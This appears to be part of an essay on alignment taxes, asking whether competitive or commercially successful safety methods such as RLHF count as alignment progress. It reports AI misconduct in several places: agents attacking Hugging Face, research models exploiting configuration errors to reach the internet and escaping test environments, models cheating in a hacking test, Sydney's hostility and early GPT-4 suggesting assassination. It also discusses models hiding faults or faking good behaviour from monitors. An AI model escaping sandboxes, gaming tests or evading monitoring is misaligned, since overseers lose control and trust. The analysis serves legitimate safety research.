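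*PropensityBench* (2025) also found little connection between ability and safe behaviour. It measures how inclined agents are to take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, and its safety score correlated at only about 0.10 with models' ratings from users' votes. All of these studies predate the leading models of December 2026, so the exact correlations may have changed again.

### Would the rule penalise useful methods?

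Ren and colleagues recommend that safety benchmarks be published with their correlation with capability, and that new benchmarks measure properties that don't already improve with capability. They also say developers shouldn't claim to have made a model safer unless its safety has improved more than its capability would predict. In the companion post, they advise safety researchers to leave strongly correlated properties to capability researchers, because ordinary progress will improve them anyway.

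That advice depends on today's correlations lasting. The post notes that TruthfulQA was less correlated with scale among weaker models, and predicts that resistance to sycophancy will also start to rise with ability. A researcher who had stopped working on truthfulness because scale seemed to solve it would have missed the honesty problem that MASK later exposed.

The main objection is that the rule would penalise methods for being useful. If a training method made models both more honest and better at their work, developers would adopt it for commercial reasons, and those with the most capable models might apply it most thoroughly. Honesty would then rise with ability, and an honesty benchmark would look like a capability test because the method had succeeded.

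As a partial answer, Ren and colleagues propose in the conference version that a safety method be judged partly by how much it makes a safety property improve with scale. Their example is RLHF, which they credit with making larger models less toxic, something pretraining and instruction tuning had struggled to do. The companion post describes the ideal as training that ties as many safety properties as possible to capability. A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability is therefore a reason to doubt that gains on the benchmark show new progress, but a good method can also produce one.

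This doesn't help a method that improves a safety property already correlated with general ability. Suppose new training halves a model's false medical claims and also makes it much better at diagnosis. Under their definition, the training would count as safety research only if it improved safety disproportionately, yet patients would be safer either way. They insist on this condition because greater ability also brings dangers, as the WMDP results show. A model that knows more medicine may also know more about making pathogens, so training that makes it more truthful by making it more capable could raise the overall risk.

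Developers can therefore still use the correlation to question a claim that a method improves safety, even though the objection shows that they shouldn't reject the method on that basis. A developer can settle the question by training two copies of a model to the same level of capability, using the safety method on only one, and comparing their safety. If the copy trained with the method is safer, the method improved safety beyond what capability alone did, however strongly the benchmark correlates with capability. That result would rule out safetywashing, but it wouldn't decide whether a method that also helps sell the model deserves credit as alignment progress.

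## Does competitiveness still tell methods apart?

Most claims of a negative alignment tax are based on a comparison with a pretrained model or with another way of training. Few studies compare a safety method with a helpful-only model, and almost none compare one with the strongest alternative. In the table below, a positive tax means the method did worse than the alternative.

| Method | Tax against the pretrained model | Tax against a helpful-only model | Tax against the strongest rival |
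|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness (InstructGPT) | Negative by labellers' preference, positive on some tests | Does not apply, since InstructGPT is close to a helpful-only model | Not measured |
| RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness (Anthropic, 2022) | Negative in large models, positive in small ones | Positive | Not measured |
| Process supervision in mathematics | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured, though negative against the outcome scorers of 2023 |
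| Refusal training of reasoning models (Huang and colleagues) | Not measured | Positive, 7 to 31 points | Not measured |
| Mixed safety and reasoning training (SAVeR²) | Not measured | About zero on reasoning, positive on harmless requests | Not measured |
| Deliberative alignment (o1) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Misuse classifiers (Claude Fable 5.1) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
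| Training coding agents not to cheat | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The reasoning models in the Huang and SAVeR² experiments already refused some harmful requests before the safety training, so they only approximate helpful-only models. The classifiers on Fable 5.1 lowered its score on one test by 5.1 points, but the comparison was with the same model under looser safeguards, so the result fits none of the columns.

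Newer releases don't fill the gaps, because developers change too much between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls Astra the company's most aligned model to date. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get around its cybersecurity rules, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated hacking test with planted opportunities to cheat, Sol tried to use them 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra is also much better at finding and exploiting security flaws. But OpenAI credits the improvement in alignment to work at several stages, from pretraining to grading, and nobody outside the company can say whether Astra would have been more or less capable without that work.

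### Everything on sale passes

Hubinger's performance criterion requires little more than that a model can do work people want. A model that people pay to use evidently can, so every safety method in commercial use passes, including RLHF, deliberative alignment and Anthropic's classifiers. The best reason for thinking that competitiveness is no longer a useful test is that it can't help anyone choose between methods if they all pass.

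Much of this success comes from selection. Developers drop methods with high taxes, so those methods never appear in products. Suppose researchers invent ten methods with taxes of −8, −4, −1, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 20 and 28 points, an average of 7. If developers keep only the methods with a tax of 2 points or less, four remain, and their average tax is −3. Someone who studied only the products would conclude that alignment usually improves a model, although seven of the ten methods made it worse.

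Measurement error increases the bias. A developer may adopt a method with a true tax of 3 points because a noisy test measured it at 1, and reject another with a true tax of 1 because the test measured it at 3. The measured taxes of adopted methods will therefore tend to be lower than their true taxes.

A few of the rejected methods are on public record. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and gave it up. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A promise to pause offers customers nothing and may lose a company its lead, so one would expect selection to remove it, though competition isn't the only possible reason for the change. Developers also modify methods until they pass the competitiveness test, as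 OpenAI did when it mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training.

Developers select for competitive methods, so learning that a deployed method is competitive is uninformative. The test is still useful because it distinguishes these methods from those with a high alignment tax, which failed it and so weren't deployed. Christiano and Hubinger wrote their versions to judge designs that nobody had built, and a researcher deciding what to work on still needs to know which designs developers would refuse to adopt.

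### The unaligned benchmark already used human ratings

The unaligned benchmark that Christiano described in 2018 is a dangerous system that learns its reward function from human ratings, much as InstructGPT did. When RLHF beats a pretrained model, the result shows that learning from human ratings works well, which Christiano had taken for granted. It can't show that a safe design beats the benchmark, because both would learn from human ratings.

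The safe design needs additions to ordinary RLHF. As a system becomes more capable, people stop understanding why it takes each action and can only rate whether the results look good. Christiano hoped to fix this through amplification, in which AI assistance helps people keep up with the system they are judging, along with techniques to make the system behave well on unusual inputs. He wanted amplification to add no significant overhead. The tax that matters in a race is the overhead these additions add to ordinary RLHF, and none of the experiments in the table measured it.

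In the invented example near the start, the pretrained model completed 40 tasks and the strongest rival 82. Suppose a safe design with amplified oversight completes 65. Its tax is −25 against the pretrained model and 17 against the rival. Its developer could truthfully report a negative tax and still lose customers to the rival.

The tax measured against the strongest rival can't fall below zero if the rival's developer knows about the method and can adopt it. For example, anyone who wanted a better mathematics system in 2023 could have copied process supervision from OpenAI's paper.

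A September 2024 LessWrong essay argued that alignment taxes could be negative, and one commenter drew a related distinction in reply. The commenter separated alignment work's average side effect on AI's general usefulness from the difference in difficulty between building the easiest safe powerful AI and the easiest dangerous one. Alignment work can make AI more useful on average even while the safe one remains much harder to build.

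For example, suppose the easiest dangerous system would take 100 units of work and the easiest safe one 150. Alignment researchers then discover something that saves 20 units on either, so the totals fall to 80 and 130. The discovery improves everyone's products, and both systems arrive sooner. But the safe system still needs 50 extra units, and as a share of the work the dangerous system takes, that gap has grown from 50% to about 63%.

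The essay accepts that a helpful side effect doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It describes a narrower goal, which is to find methods so useful that anyone trying to build the most capable AI would choose them over approaches that offer similar gains without the safety. In the example, such a method might cut the safe system's cost from 150 to 90 and leave the dangerous one at 100, so that the easiest powerful AI to build would be a safe one. Nobody has shown that any method in the table does this. InstructGPT's training comes closest on adoption, since every leading developer now trains assistants on human preferences, but the same training can make a model that helps with anything.

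Another commenter asked what else the money could buy. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on a safety method that raises a model's score by 5 points, when $10 million of ordinary training would have raised it by 9. The tax is −5 points compared with spending nothing and 4 points compared with ordinary training. Studies that report a negative tax almost always compare the method with spending nothing.

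### Performance, cost and date

Methods that all pass the performance test can still differ greatly in cost and delay. Kokotajlo distinguished performance, cost and date competitiveness because different kinds would matter in different futures, and illustrated this with three scenarios.

In one scenario, an AI system becomes capable enough to improve very rapidly, and whoever has it gains a decisive advantage. A project that takes 100 days longer than its rival loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In a slower scenario, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and control goes to the designs with the best combination of performance and cost. A delay of 100 days would hardly matter. In the last scenario, several powerful factions manoeuvre against one another for almost a decade. Each needs the most capable AI advisers it can get,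 and price matters much less.

The same safety proposal can pass in one of these futures and fail in another. Kokotajlo thought that training leading AI systems to have human values would probably take longer to get right than other approaches but reduce performance only slightly, so it suits the slow scenario. Amplification might be ready sooner but be more expensive and less capable. These drawbacks matter less if the system only has to be the first to reach the point of rapid improvement. AI systems designed to avoid much impact on the world could do well in ordinary jobs but badly as advisers to world leaders. Kokotajlo offered these as quick illustrations rather than carefully considered forecasts.

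Existing methods also differ in this way, and a single figure for the alignment tax would hide the differences. Process supervision improved performance but added the expense of human labels. Misuse classifiers reduce performance on some tasks, but they can let a developer that won't sell a dangerous model without safeguards release it sooner.

Kokotajlo also worried that a slow contest on performance and cost would give people time to strip out whatever humans value but customers don't pay for. But a very fast race leaves too little time for alignment, so he suggested that the best hope might be moderate time pressure.

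### Delay in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's safety work began to visibly delay its products. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and reports that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

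OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated a security incident. Its monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The company also gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, as CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so customers waited weeks rather than months. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes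 reports that in it the company acknowledged that its stronger requirements for evidence slow releases, but said they give it more confidence to proceed.

These delays are a tax in Leike's sense of time to deployment. Whether they fail Hubinger's test of training competitiveness depends on the size of the developer's lead. The two pauses add up to nearly four weeks, which would erase a two-week lead over rivals but not a two-month one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had gained unauthorised access during testing, after Anthropic accidentally gave them an internet connection. When two developers face similar risks and only one pauses, that developer loses the full length of the pause to its rival.

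Some of this delay would probably have happened without any concern for safety. A company whose agents break into another firm's systems has legal reasons to stop and fix the problem. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments, and asked the court to require safeguards. The strongest rival that could stay in business might have lost some of those weeks too. Much of the work was also on security measures such as isolating networks, which limit what a badly behaved model can reach but don't make it behave better. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearer case, because OpenAI shelved a finished product over its own safety standards.

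OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored, though this varies substantially between workloads. That is a 20% tax by Leike's compute measure, which a company with OpenAI's income can afford. But a constant 20% tax would fail Christiano's condition, which requires the tax to shrink.

The compute needed for monitoring might not stay constant. Detectors that read the model's internal activity check every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which are slower and use more compute. If later models gave less cause for suspicion, fewer cases would reach the investigators. OpenAI's stated goal is for models to be aligned well enough that the safeguards never trigger. But more capable models may be better at hiding what they are doing, in which case the detectors would need to be replaced with something that uses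 more compute.

### A tax that changes with capability

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety tax as a curve that can rise or fall as a technology becomes more powerful, so a flat percentage is only one possible shape. The tax is S/C, where C is a level of capability and S is the level of safety that averts the danger at that point, both measured by the total investment needed to reach them.

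Some problems have a lasting solution, after which S levels off and the tax shrinks towards zero. Fire-resistant materials, for instance, protect much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. Computer security has no lasting solution, because each change in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. Cotton-Barratt expects mixtures to be common, with a large problem that only needs solving once and a smaller cost that continues forever.

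The curve also depends on how much risk people will accept, so Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk. The figures below are invented.

| Total invested in capability | Safety investment for a risk below 10% | Tax | Safety investment for a risk below 1% | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.01 billion | 1% | $0.05 billion | 5% |
| $10 billion | $0.2 billion | 2% | $1 billion | 10% |
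| $100 billion | $20 billion | 20% | $150 billion | 150% |
| $1,000 billion | $50 billion | 5% | $300 billion | 30% |

Researchers who measured the tax at $10 billion of capability investment would find 2% or 10% and might reasonably call the safety method competitive. To get from there to $100 billion while keeping the risk below 1%, developers would have to invest another $90 billion in capability and $149 billion in safety. Developers willing to accept a 10% risk would have to invest only $19.8 billion in safety. The temptation to accept the higher risk is therefore greatest at the peak, when the technology is also dangerous enough for the difference to matter.

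Cotton-Barratt guesses that how high the tax peaks matters most for whether people can coordinate to pay it, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and where the tax eventually settles. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be relatively easy to manage, but one that reaches 1,000 times the spending on capability would take very serious coordination.

Christiano's condition concerns only where the tax settles. In the invented table, the tax could keep falling towards zero after the last row, which would satisfy the condition, but developers might already have abandoned the method at $100 billion. A method can also fail the condition and still survive, if developers find it easy to agree on a small permanent tax. A researcher who wants to know whether a method will survive competition therefore has to ask how high the tax peaks as well as where it settles.

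Cotton-Barratt expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. None of the experiments in the comparison table used such a system, and most used models far weaker than today's. Canale's warning about extrapolating from small models applies here. A low tax on a 7-billion-parameter model is some evidence about the early part of the curve, but very little evidence about the peak.

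OpenAI's experience with Astra resembles a small, sudden rise in the alignment tax. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, then required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still waiting to meet the new security standard. Cotton-Barratt mentions that some safety work may only be possible once a capability exists, which is a reason to expect such jumps.

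Separate curves for different levels of risk also matter for today's measurements. Training on Huang and colleagues' short refusals damaged reasoning much more than training on their longer ones, but it also left far fewer harmful answers. The two results don't lie on one curve, because the datasets contained different kinds of examples. But either tax would mislead a reader who didn't know how safe the model had become.

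Cotton-Barratt's model simplifies by treating capability and safety as single quantities. A developer can be far ahead on resistance to misuse but far behind on honesty, and money spent on one kind of AI may be of little use if another kind replaces it. The curves help show which measurements are missing, but nobody yet has the data to draw them for real systems.

### AI systems that do alignment research

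How large an alignment tax is acceptable also depends on what the AI system is for. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggested that a performance tax of 10x or even 100x might be acceptable for systems doing alignment research. Whether a tax that large is workable depends on how much research there is to do.

Each new generation of AI may need a fixed amount of new alignment work. In Leike's example, where the untaxed research costs 1% of the new system's development budget, a tax of 100 times that amount would raise the research cost to 101% of the budget and more than double the cost of the project. Such a tax would be bearable only if the untaxed research cost much less, around 0.1% of the budget. Leike added that the argument fails if the tax rises sharply with each generation, since the costs then compound.

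Alternatively, researchers may need to find a solution only once, after which it works at any scale. In that case, the total cost only has to be less than humanity can raise in time. If $10 billion were available and the untaxed research would cost $50 million, even a tax of 100 times that amount would bring the total to only about $5 billion.

Delay still matters in both cases. Leike warned that if alignment research fell behind, people would have to slow or pause AI development, which would be very hard to coordinate. The form of a system's performance tax therefore matters too. A system that needs 100 attempts at each problem can run them in parallel on more processors and lose little time, but one that needs 100 times as many sequential steps may finish after the answer has stopped being useful. OpenAI's security measures in August delayed some of its own research, and the company chose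 to move safety and alignment workloads to the new protected environments first.

A design that fails as a product can therefore still pass as a research tool. Alignment researchers might accept microscope AI, despite its commercial weakness, if it helped them understand what a model had learned.

### A threshold, with the rival named

Competitiveness is a more useful test when researchers state what the AI system is for, which alternative they are comparing it with, how much risk is acceptable and at what level of capability. They can then ask whether the method's performance loss, expense and delay are each small enough for the developer to accept.

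The competitiveness test should result in a pass or a fail. Suppose a developer can fall 5 points behind its strongest rival and still be competitive, and it is choosing between three methods.

| Method | Tax against the strongest rival | Reduction in the risk of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 points | 5% |
| B | 2 points | 60% |
| C | 15 points | 90% |

If the developer maximises competitiveness, it picks A, which does almost nothing for safety. If it treats competitiveness as a threshold, both methods pass and it picks B, which is much safer. Once a method is competitive enough to use, making it more competitive is a commercial advantage and shouldn't count in its favour as a safety method. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows the danger of maximising, because users in the test preferred the new version even though it was less aligned.

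The strongest rival is harder to identify than a pretrained model, because it may not exist. Developers could approximate it on a small scale by training two models with the same total budget, one with the safety method and the other with whatever additional training raised its capabilities most. Repeating this at several sizes would also show whether the tax rose with model size. The estimate would still be rough, because it would leave out ideas that rivals have and the developers don't.

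OpenAI already treats safety as a threshold. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, it doesn't deploy a model with High capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and for Critical capability it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A method then has to be both safe enough and competitive enough, and there may be no method that is both.

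Developers then have two options. One is to accept more risk. AiNews quotes a clause in OpenAI's framework under which the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The other is for all developers to accept a higher tax, so that none falls behind the others. OpenAI has said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. In the invented example, if a rule obliged every developer to cut the risk by 90%, each would lose 15 points. Method C would pass because no developer would be at a disadvantage.

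## Does commercial success count as alignment progress?

A safety method can pass the competitiveness test so easily that every developer adopts it, including those with no interest in safety. How much credit its inventors deserve for making AI safer then depends on three questions:

- Did the method reduce a failure that matters?
- Would developers have adopted it anyway, and how much later?
- What else did it speed up?

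Popularity affects all three answers, but in different directions. A popular method is used in more models, so it reduces the fault it addresses more widely. But if customers want it badly, someone would probably have built it anyway to make money, and its success draws more investment into AI.

### The case for credit

The September 2024 LessWrong essay in favour of negative alignment taxes starts from the premise that nobody can stop the push towards more capable AI, because there is too much money behind it. Developers who won't give up performance for safety will reject a safety method that makes AI worse but adopt one that makes it better. In the essay's best case, such a method would also eliminate the risk of human extinction, and even a reckless company would build safe AI simply to stay in business.

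RLHF is the essay's main example of a method that spread this way. The essay supposes that leading developers adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete, and probably not because they feared a catastrophe. It concedes that RLHF is imperfect and probably won't work on much more powerful systems. It describes as more promising some designs that nobody has built yet, such as an agent whose goals include the goals of the people around it. Such an agent would have a reason not to harm people, and it might also be better at working with them.

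An essay from Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, calls methods of this kind alignment windfalls. A windfall is an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and also to improve its finances within 3 to 12 months. Startups are good at finding profitable ideas because so many try different things. But each one looks only a few months ahead, and one that found a windfall would want to keep it secret. Safety researchers can therefore help by looking for windfalls and publishing them. Governments can create more windfalls by penalising the unsafe alternative, and public opinion can create them too. Volvo spent decades advertising its crumple zones and airbags, and Elicit hopes that AI companies will one day compete on safety in the same way.

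Elicit's own example is factored cognition, dividing a large question into small tasks that people can check separately. Its customers are researchers who stake their reputations on the product's answers, so a process they can check is much of what they pay for. Safety and usefulness coincide unusually well for these buyers, but may not for someone who wants a quick answer and won't look at the steps. The definition of a windfall is also weak because it depends on what a company *expects* to help with alignment, and a company can easily come to expect this of whatever it sells.

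### Faults that raters don't recognise

The main argument against giving RLHF credit is that it removes only the faults that human raters recognise. The remaining faults become harder to find because the model looks fine. One critic who replied to the 2024 essay concluded that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse. If people judge alignment by whether a model does anything recognisably bad, RLHF will almost certainly produce encouraging results, whatever the model would do where raters can't judge it. Researchers who trust those results may stop working on the problem.

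The critic wanted people to judge RLHF by its effects on society instead. Developers can use RLHF to train a moderator that removes spambots from a website, or to train a spambot that people mistake for a human. The critic thought the spambot would be easier to train.

Wen and colleagues' experiment supports part of this argument, because training on approval made their models more convincing without making them more accurate. It doesn't show that researchers stop looking for hidden faults, since Wen and colleagues were looking for some themselves. Faults that people recognise can also be serious. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early helpful-only version of GPT-4, found it "totally amoral", and it once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress. OpenAI deserves some credit for training the public version to avoid such answers.

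*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a more general reason to distrust commercial success as evidence of alignment progress. Most AI research tries to improve average performance, while alignment research has to limit the worst outcomes, including those that an attacker or the system itself might cause. Customers mostly experience average performance. Suppose new training halves a model's everyday mistakes, from 10% of answers to 5%, but leaves a dangerous fault that appears in one conversation in a million. Customers will be happier with the model, but if they have a billion conversations a day, the fault will still appear about 1,000 times a day.

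RLHF's continued success has nevertheless persuaded some people in AI safety that ordinary training may be enough to align AI. Another writer on LessWrong found this puzzling, because researchers had long expected RLHF to work, or seem to work, for quite a while as models grew. They expected the failures they feared to come later, for instance once a model could fake good behaviour during training. If both optimists and pessimists predicted the success so far, it gives little reason to switch views.

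### Christiano's defence of the early work

In early 2023, Christiano defended the work he had done on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had never expected RLHF to be sufficient, and has called it "obviously inadequate for aligning really powerful models". He worked on it because the methods he had more hope for, such as amplification, also train a model on expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so they had no interest in the problems that would come up once it worked. Getting the simple version to work let researchers study real failures instead of arguing about predicted ones, and learn the engineering that later methods would need.

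In response to the charge that RLHF hides faults, Christiano also argued that researchers can still train models without it. They can also train a model with weak judges, then use stronger judges to find the bad behaviour it learned that the weak ones missed. Wen and colleagues did roughly this in 2024. Christiano doubted that leaving visible faults unfixed would push companies towards deeper solutions, because most of those faults have other superficial fixes.

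But Christiano wrote that research that improves RLHF isn't automatically alignment work or even beneficial, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. His examples included failures too rare to appear in the training data, questions whose answers people can't judge, and models that seem to have information they leave out of their answers. By this standard, making a chatbot more popular doesn't by itself count as alignment progress.

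As for the harm, Christiano thought RLHF added little to companies' income at the time, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

### How much did ChatGPT owe to RLHF?

ChatGPT had launched less than two months before Christiano's defence, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found the low estimate baffling. In his view, RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

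Christiano replied by comparing two OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning, including on model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. It then trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons suggesting that 003 was better, but only modestly. He thought ChatGPT's impact came less from reinforcement learning than from OpenAI training it to talk directly with ordinary users, making it easy for anyone to try, and releasing it to a public that hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He expected that a ChatGPT trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same impact.

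The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed other things between the models, such as the pretraining data. And because 002 had also learned from outputs that people rated highly, the comparison tests what reinforcement learning adds and is weak evidence about human feedback as a whole. There was also some evidence for a larger difference. Labellers had clearly preferred InstructGPT to the imitation-only model, and a commenter who had tried to hold conversations with 002 found ChatGPT clearly better on the day of its release.

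Habryka replied that RLHF made it much easier to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Another participant suggested that RLHF might improve a model's good answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones. Companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by how badly it might behave, so a modest average improvement could still have been commercially decisive.

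A possible test came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot, later known as Sydney, in its search engine Bing. Sydney was hostile to some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed what the next best method produces, and it wasn't a viable product.

Others disputed this reading. One commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in a way that two models without RLHF, text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, did not. Sydney could also read web pages, and some users planted text online to steer it, an attack that didn't apply to ChatGPT. Habryka offered to bet that Sydney would still fail far worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone. Sydney is weak evidence either way, because the argument depends on a guess about how Microsoft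 trained it.

If Habryka was right about why RLHF mattered, the same effect counts both for and against it. RLHF made ChatGPT a commercial success by preventing behaviour that people recognised as bad, and preventing that behaviour is also the best reason to think RLHF made models safer.

### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT added about $10 billion to investment in AI. To defend the figure, Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. About half of that might vary with events, and about half of the variation might depend on which products succeeded, which left $50–125 billion. Attributing 8–20% of this to ChatGPT, as the most successful product of recent years, gave $10 billion.

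Christiano had first objected that if ChatGPT mattered this much, so did OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, better chips and many other things, and that the effects would add up to far more than the total variation. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. When causes are independent, their variances add up, not their sizes. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, it could have 100 independent causes that each typically move it by $10 billion:

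√(100 × 10²) = 100

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was probably happy to accept the figure of a 2–5% rise in investment. He estimated that this could bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks closer in total. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, where each dollar might speed it up three to five times as much.

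These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Halving the estimates gives 0.5–2 weeks for Christiano's and 4–8 weeks for Habryka's, though Christiano would have given RLHF a smaller share.

All of these numbers are guesses, and another participant thought the starting figure was far too high. They argued that if four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, each would need to hire about 55,000 people, which seemed impossible in a year. They suggested a combined total of $50 billion for the major companies instead. Adding $10 billion to that total would be a 20% rise, so either ChatGPT's effect was much larger than 2–5% or it brought in less than $10 billion.

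Measuring the harm in weeks also leaves some of it out. Habryka worried most about the number of companies entering the race, and expected regulation to be much harder once Microsoft and Google had both committed to AI. Christiano agreed that new entrants probably mattered more than the change in timing.

He also thought the better argument against safety researchers' influence was that they had helped train large language models at all. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, has confirmed that OpenAI's work on scaling up models took place in its safety team. The team thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take both the team and safety seriously. If the scaling work sped up AI, it did so under the name of safety research, though it was not an alignment method.

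### Inevitable or harmful?

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or made him responsible for RLHF's harmful effect on capabilities.

Christiano rejected both halves. He argued that almost all scientific work, including scaling up language models, brings forward something that would have happened later, and nobody thinks that makes scaling harmless. If RLHF wasn't inevitable, its harm still has to be weighed against its benefits. He also wanted developers to adopt a clean method with a reward they could change before they settled on cruder tricks that gave them less control.

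Both replies fit into a simple formula. If a method arrives T months early, b is the benefit to safety of each month and h is the harm, then

net benefit = T × (b − h)

Even if a method was inevitable, safety researchers may have brought it forward, so T is finite but need not be zero. Suppose they bring it forward by 12 months. If each of those months adds 0.3 months of progress to alignment research and brings dangerous AI 0.1 months closer, the net gain is 12 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 2.4 months. If each month adds only 0.05 months of alignment progress, the net loss is 0.6 months.

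The benefit may well have been small in the early years, and Christiano thought this was the best argument against the impact of his work. Most of the research that was supposed to build on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to start giving interesting results with a smaller version of GPT-3, but they needed models about 100 times larger than he expected. Researchers could have spent those years on methods that worked with small models and let companies develop RLHF when they needed it.

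Nobody knows how long that would have taken. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused company with its own RLHF system, and that it had many of the same people. Christiano expected that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have done it without him. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, so his example didn't show what a purely commercial team would have done.

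### Research that companies will fund anyway

The researcher Andrew Critch had rated fields of AI research by how neglected they were before any of this happened. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave each field subjective scores out of 10, of which these are some:

| Field | Helps prevent human extinction or similar disasters | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
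|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability (understanding how models reach decisions) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave preference learning, the field that includes RLHF, a score of only 1 for helpfulness. He expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers well enough to sell products and advertisements. He also expected progress on alignment in general to bring powerful AI into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about it.

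The prediction that preference learning wouldn't be neglected has held up well, since every leading developer now trains assistants on human preferences. However, a low neglect score can help researchers decide which fields to avoid next, but it doesn't settle how much credit earlier researchers deserve. Critch gave the same field a neglect score of 5 for 2015, about when Christiano began writing about it. Commercial interest doesn't make a field useless either. Critch expected interpretability to become much less neglected and still gave it an 8 for helpfulness.

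In the comments, Christiano questioned the assumption that making AI more reliable mostly means it is released earlier. Critch thought companies release a system once it is reliable enough. If the threshold is a score of 90, research that gets a system there a year sooner changes when customers get it, but not how reliable it is. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 150. Without the research, it might release a system that scores 80 for reliability and 70 for speed. With the research, it might release one that scores 90 and 60, so customers would get a more reliable but slower system.

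Recent events give each of them some support. Gray Swan found very different cheating rates among models available at the same time, so the industry has no common threshold for honesty. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's own standards, then released a later version weeks afterwards. At a company that works this way, a better safety method can bring a release forward, but it makes the released model safer only if the company also raises its standard.

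Critch also described how a method can count as progress without commercial success. Companies can resist a proposed rule by saying it is technically impossible to follow, so researchers who show in advance that it is possible make the rule easier to pass. A method with a positive tax could serve this purpose as well as one with a negative tax, and it may need such a rule more, because developers won't adopt it unless they all have to.

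### Side effects on capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, used the term "capabilities externality" for safety work that also makes AI more capable in general. One of their examples was learning from human feedback. Training a model on people's preferences across many tasks can amount to making it more intelligent, because "users prefer smarter models". They suggested teaching models about more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, rather than about which answers people like.

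They thought capability had mixed effects on safety. A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage on purpose. They therefore asked researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and capability, and to show that it improves the balance between them. They said more cautious researchers should try to leave general capability unchanged.

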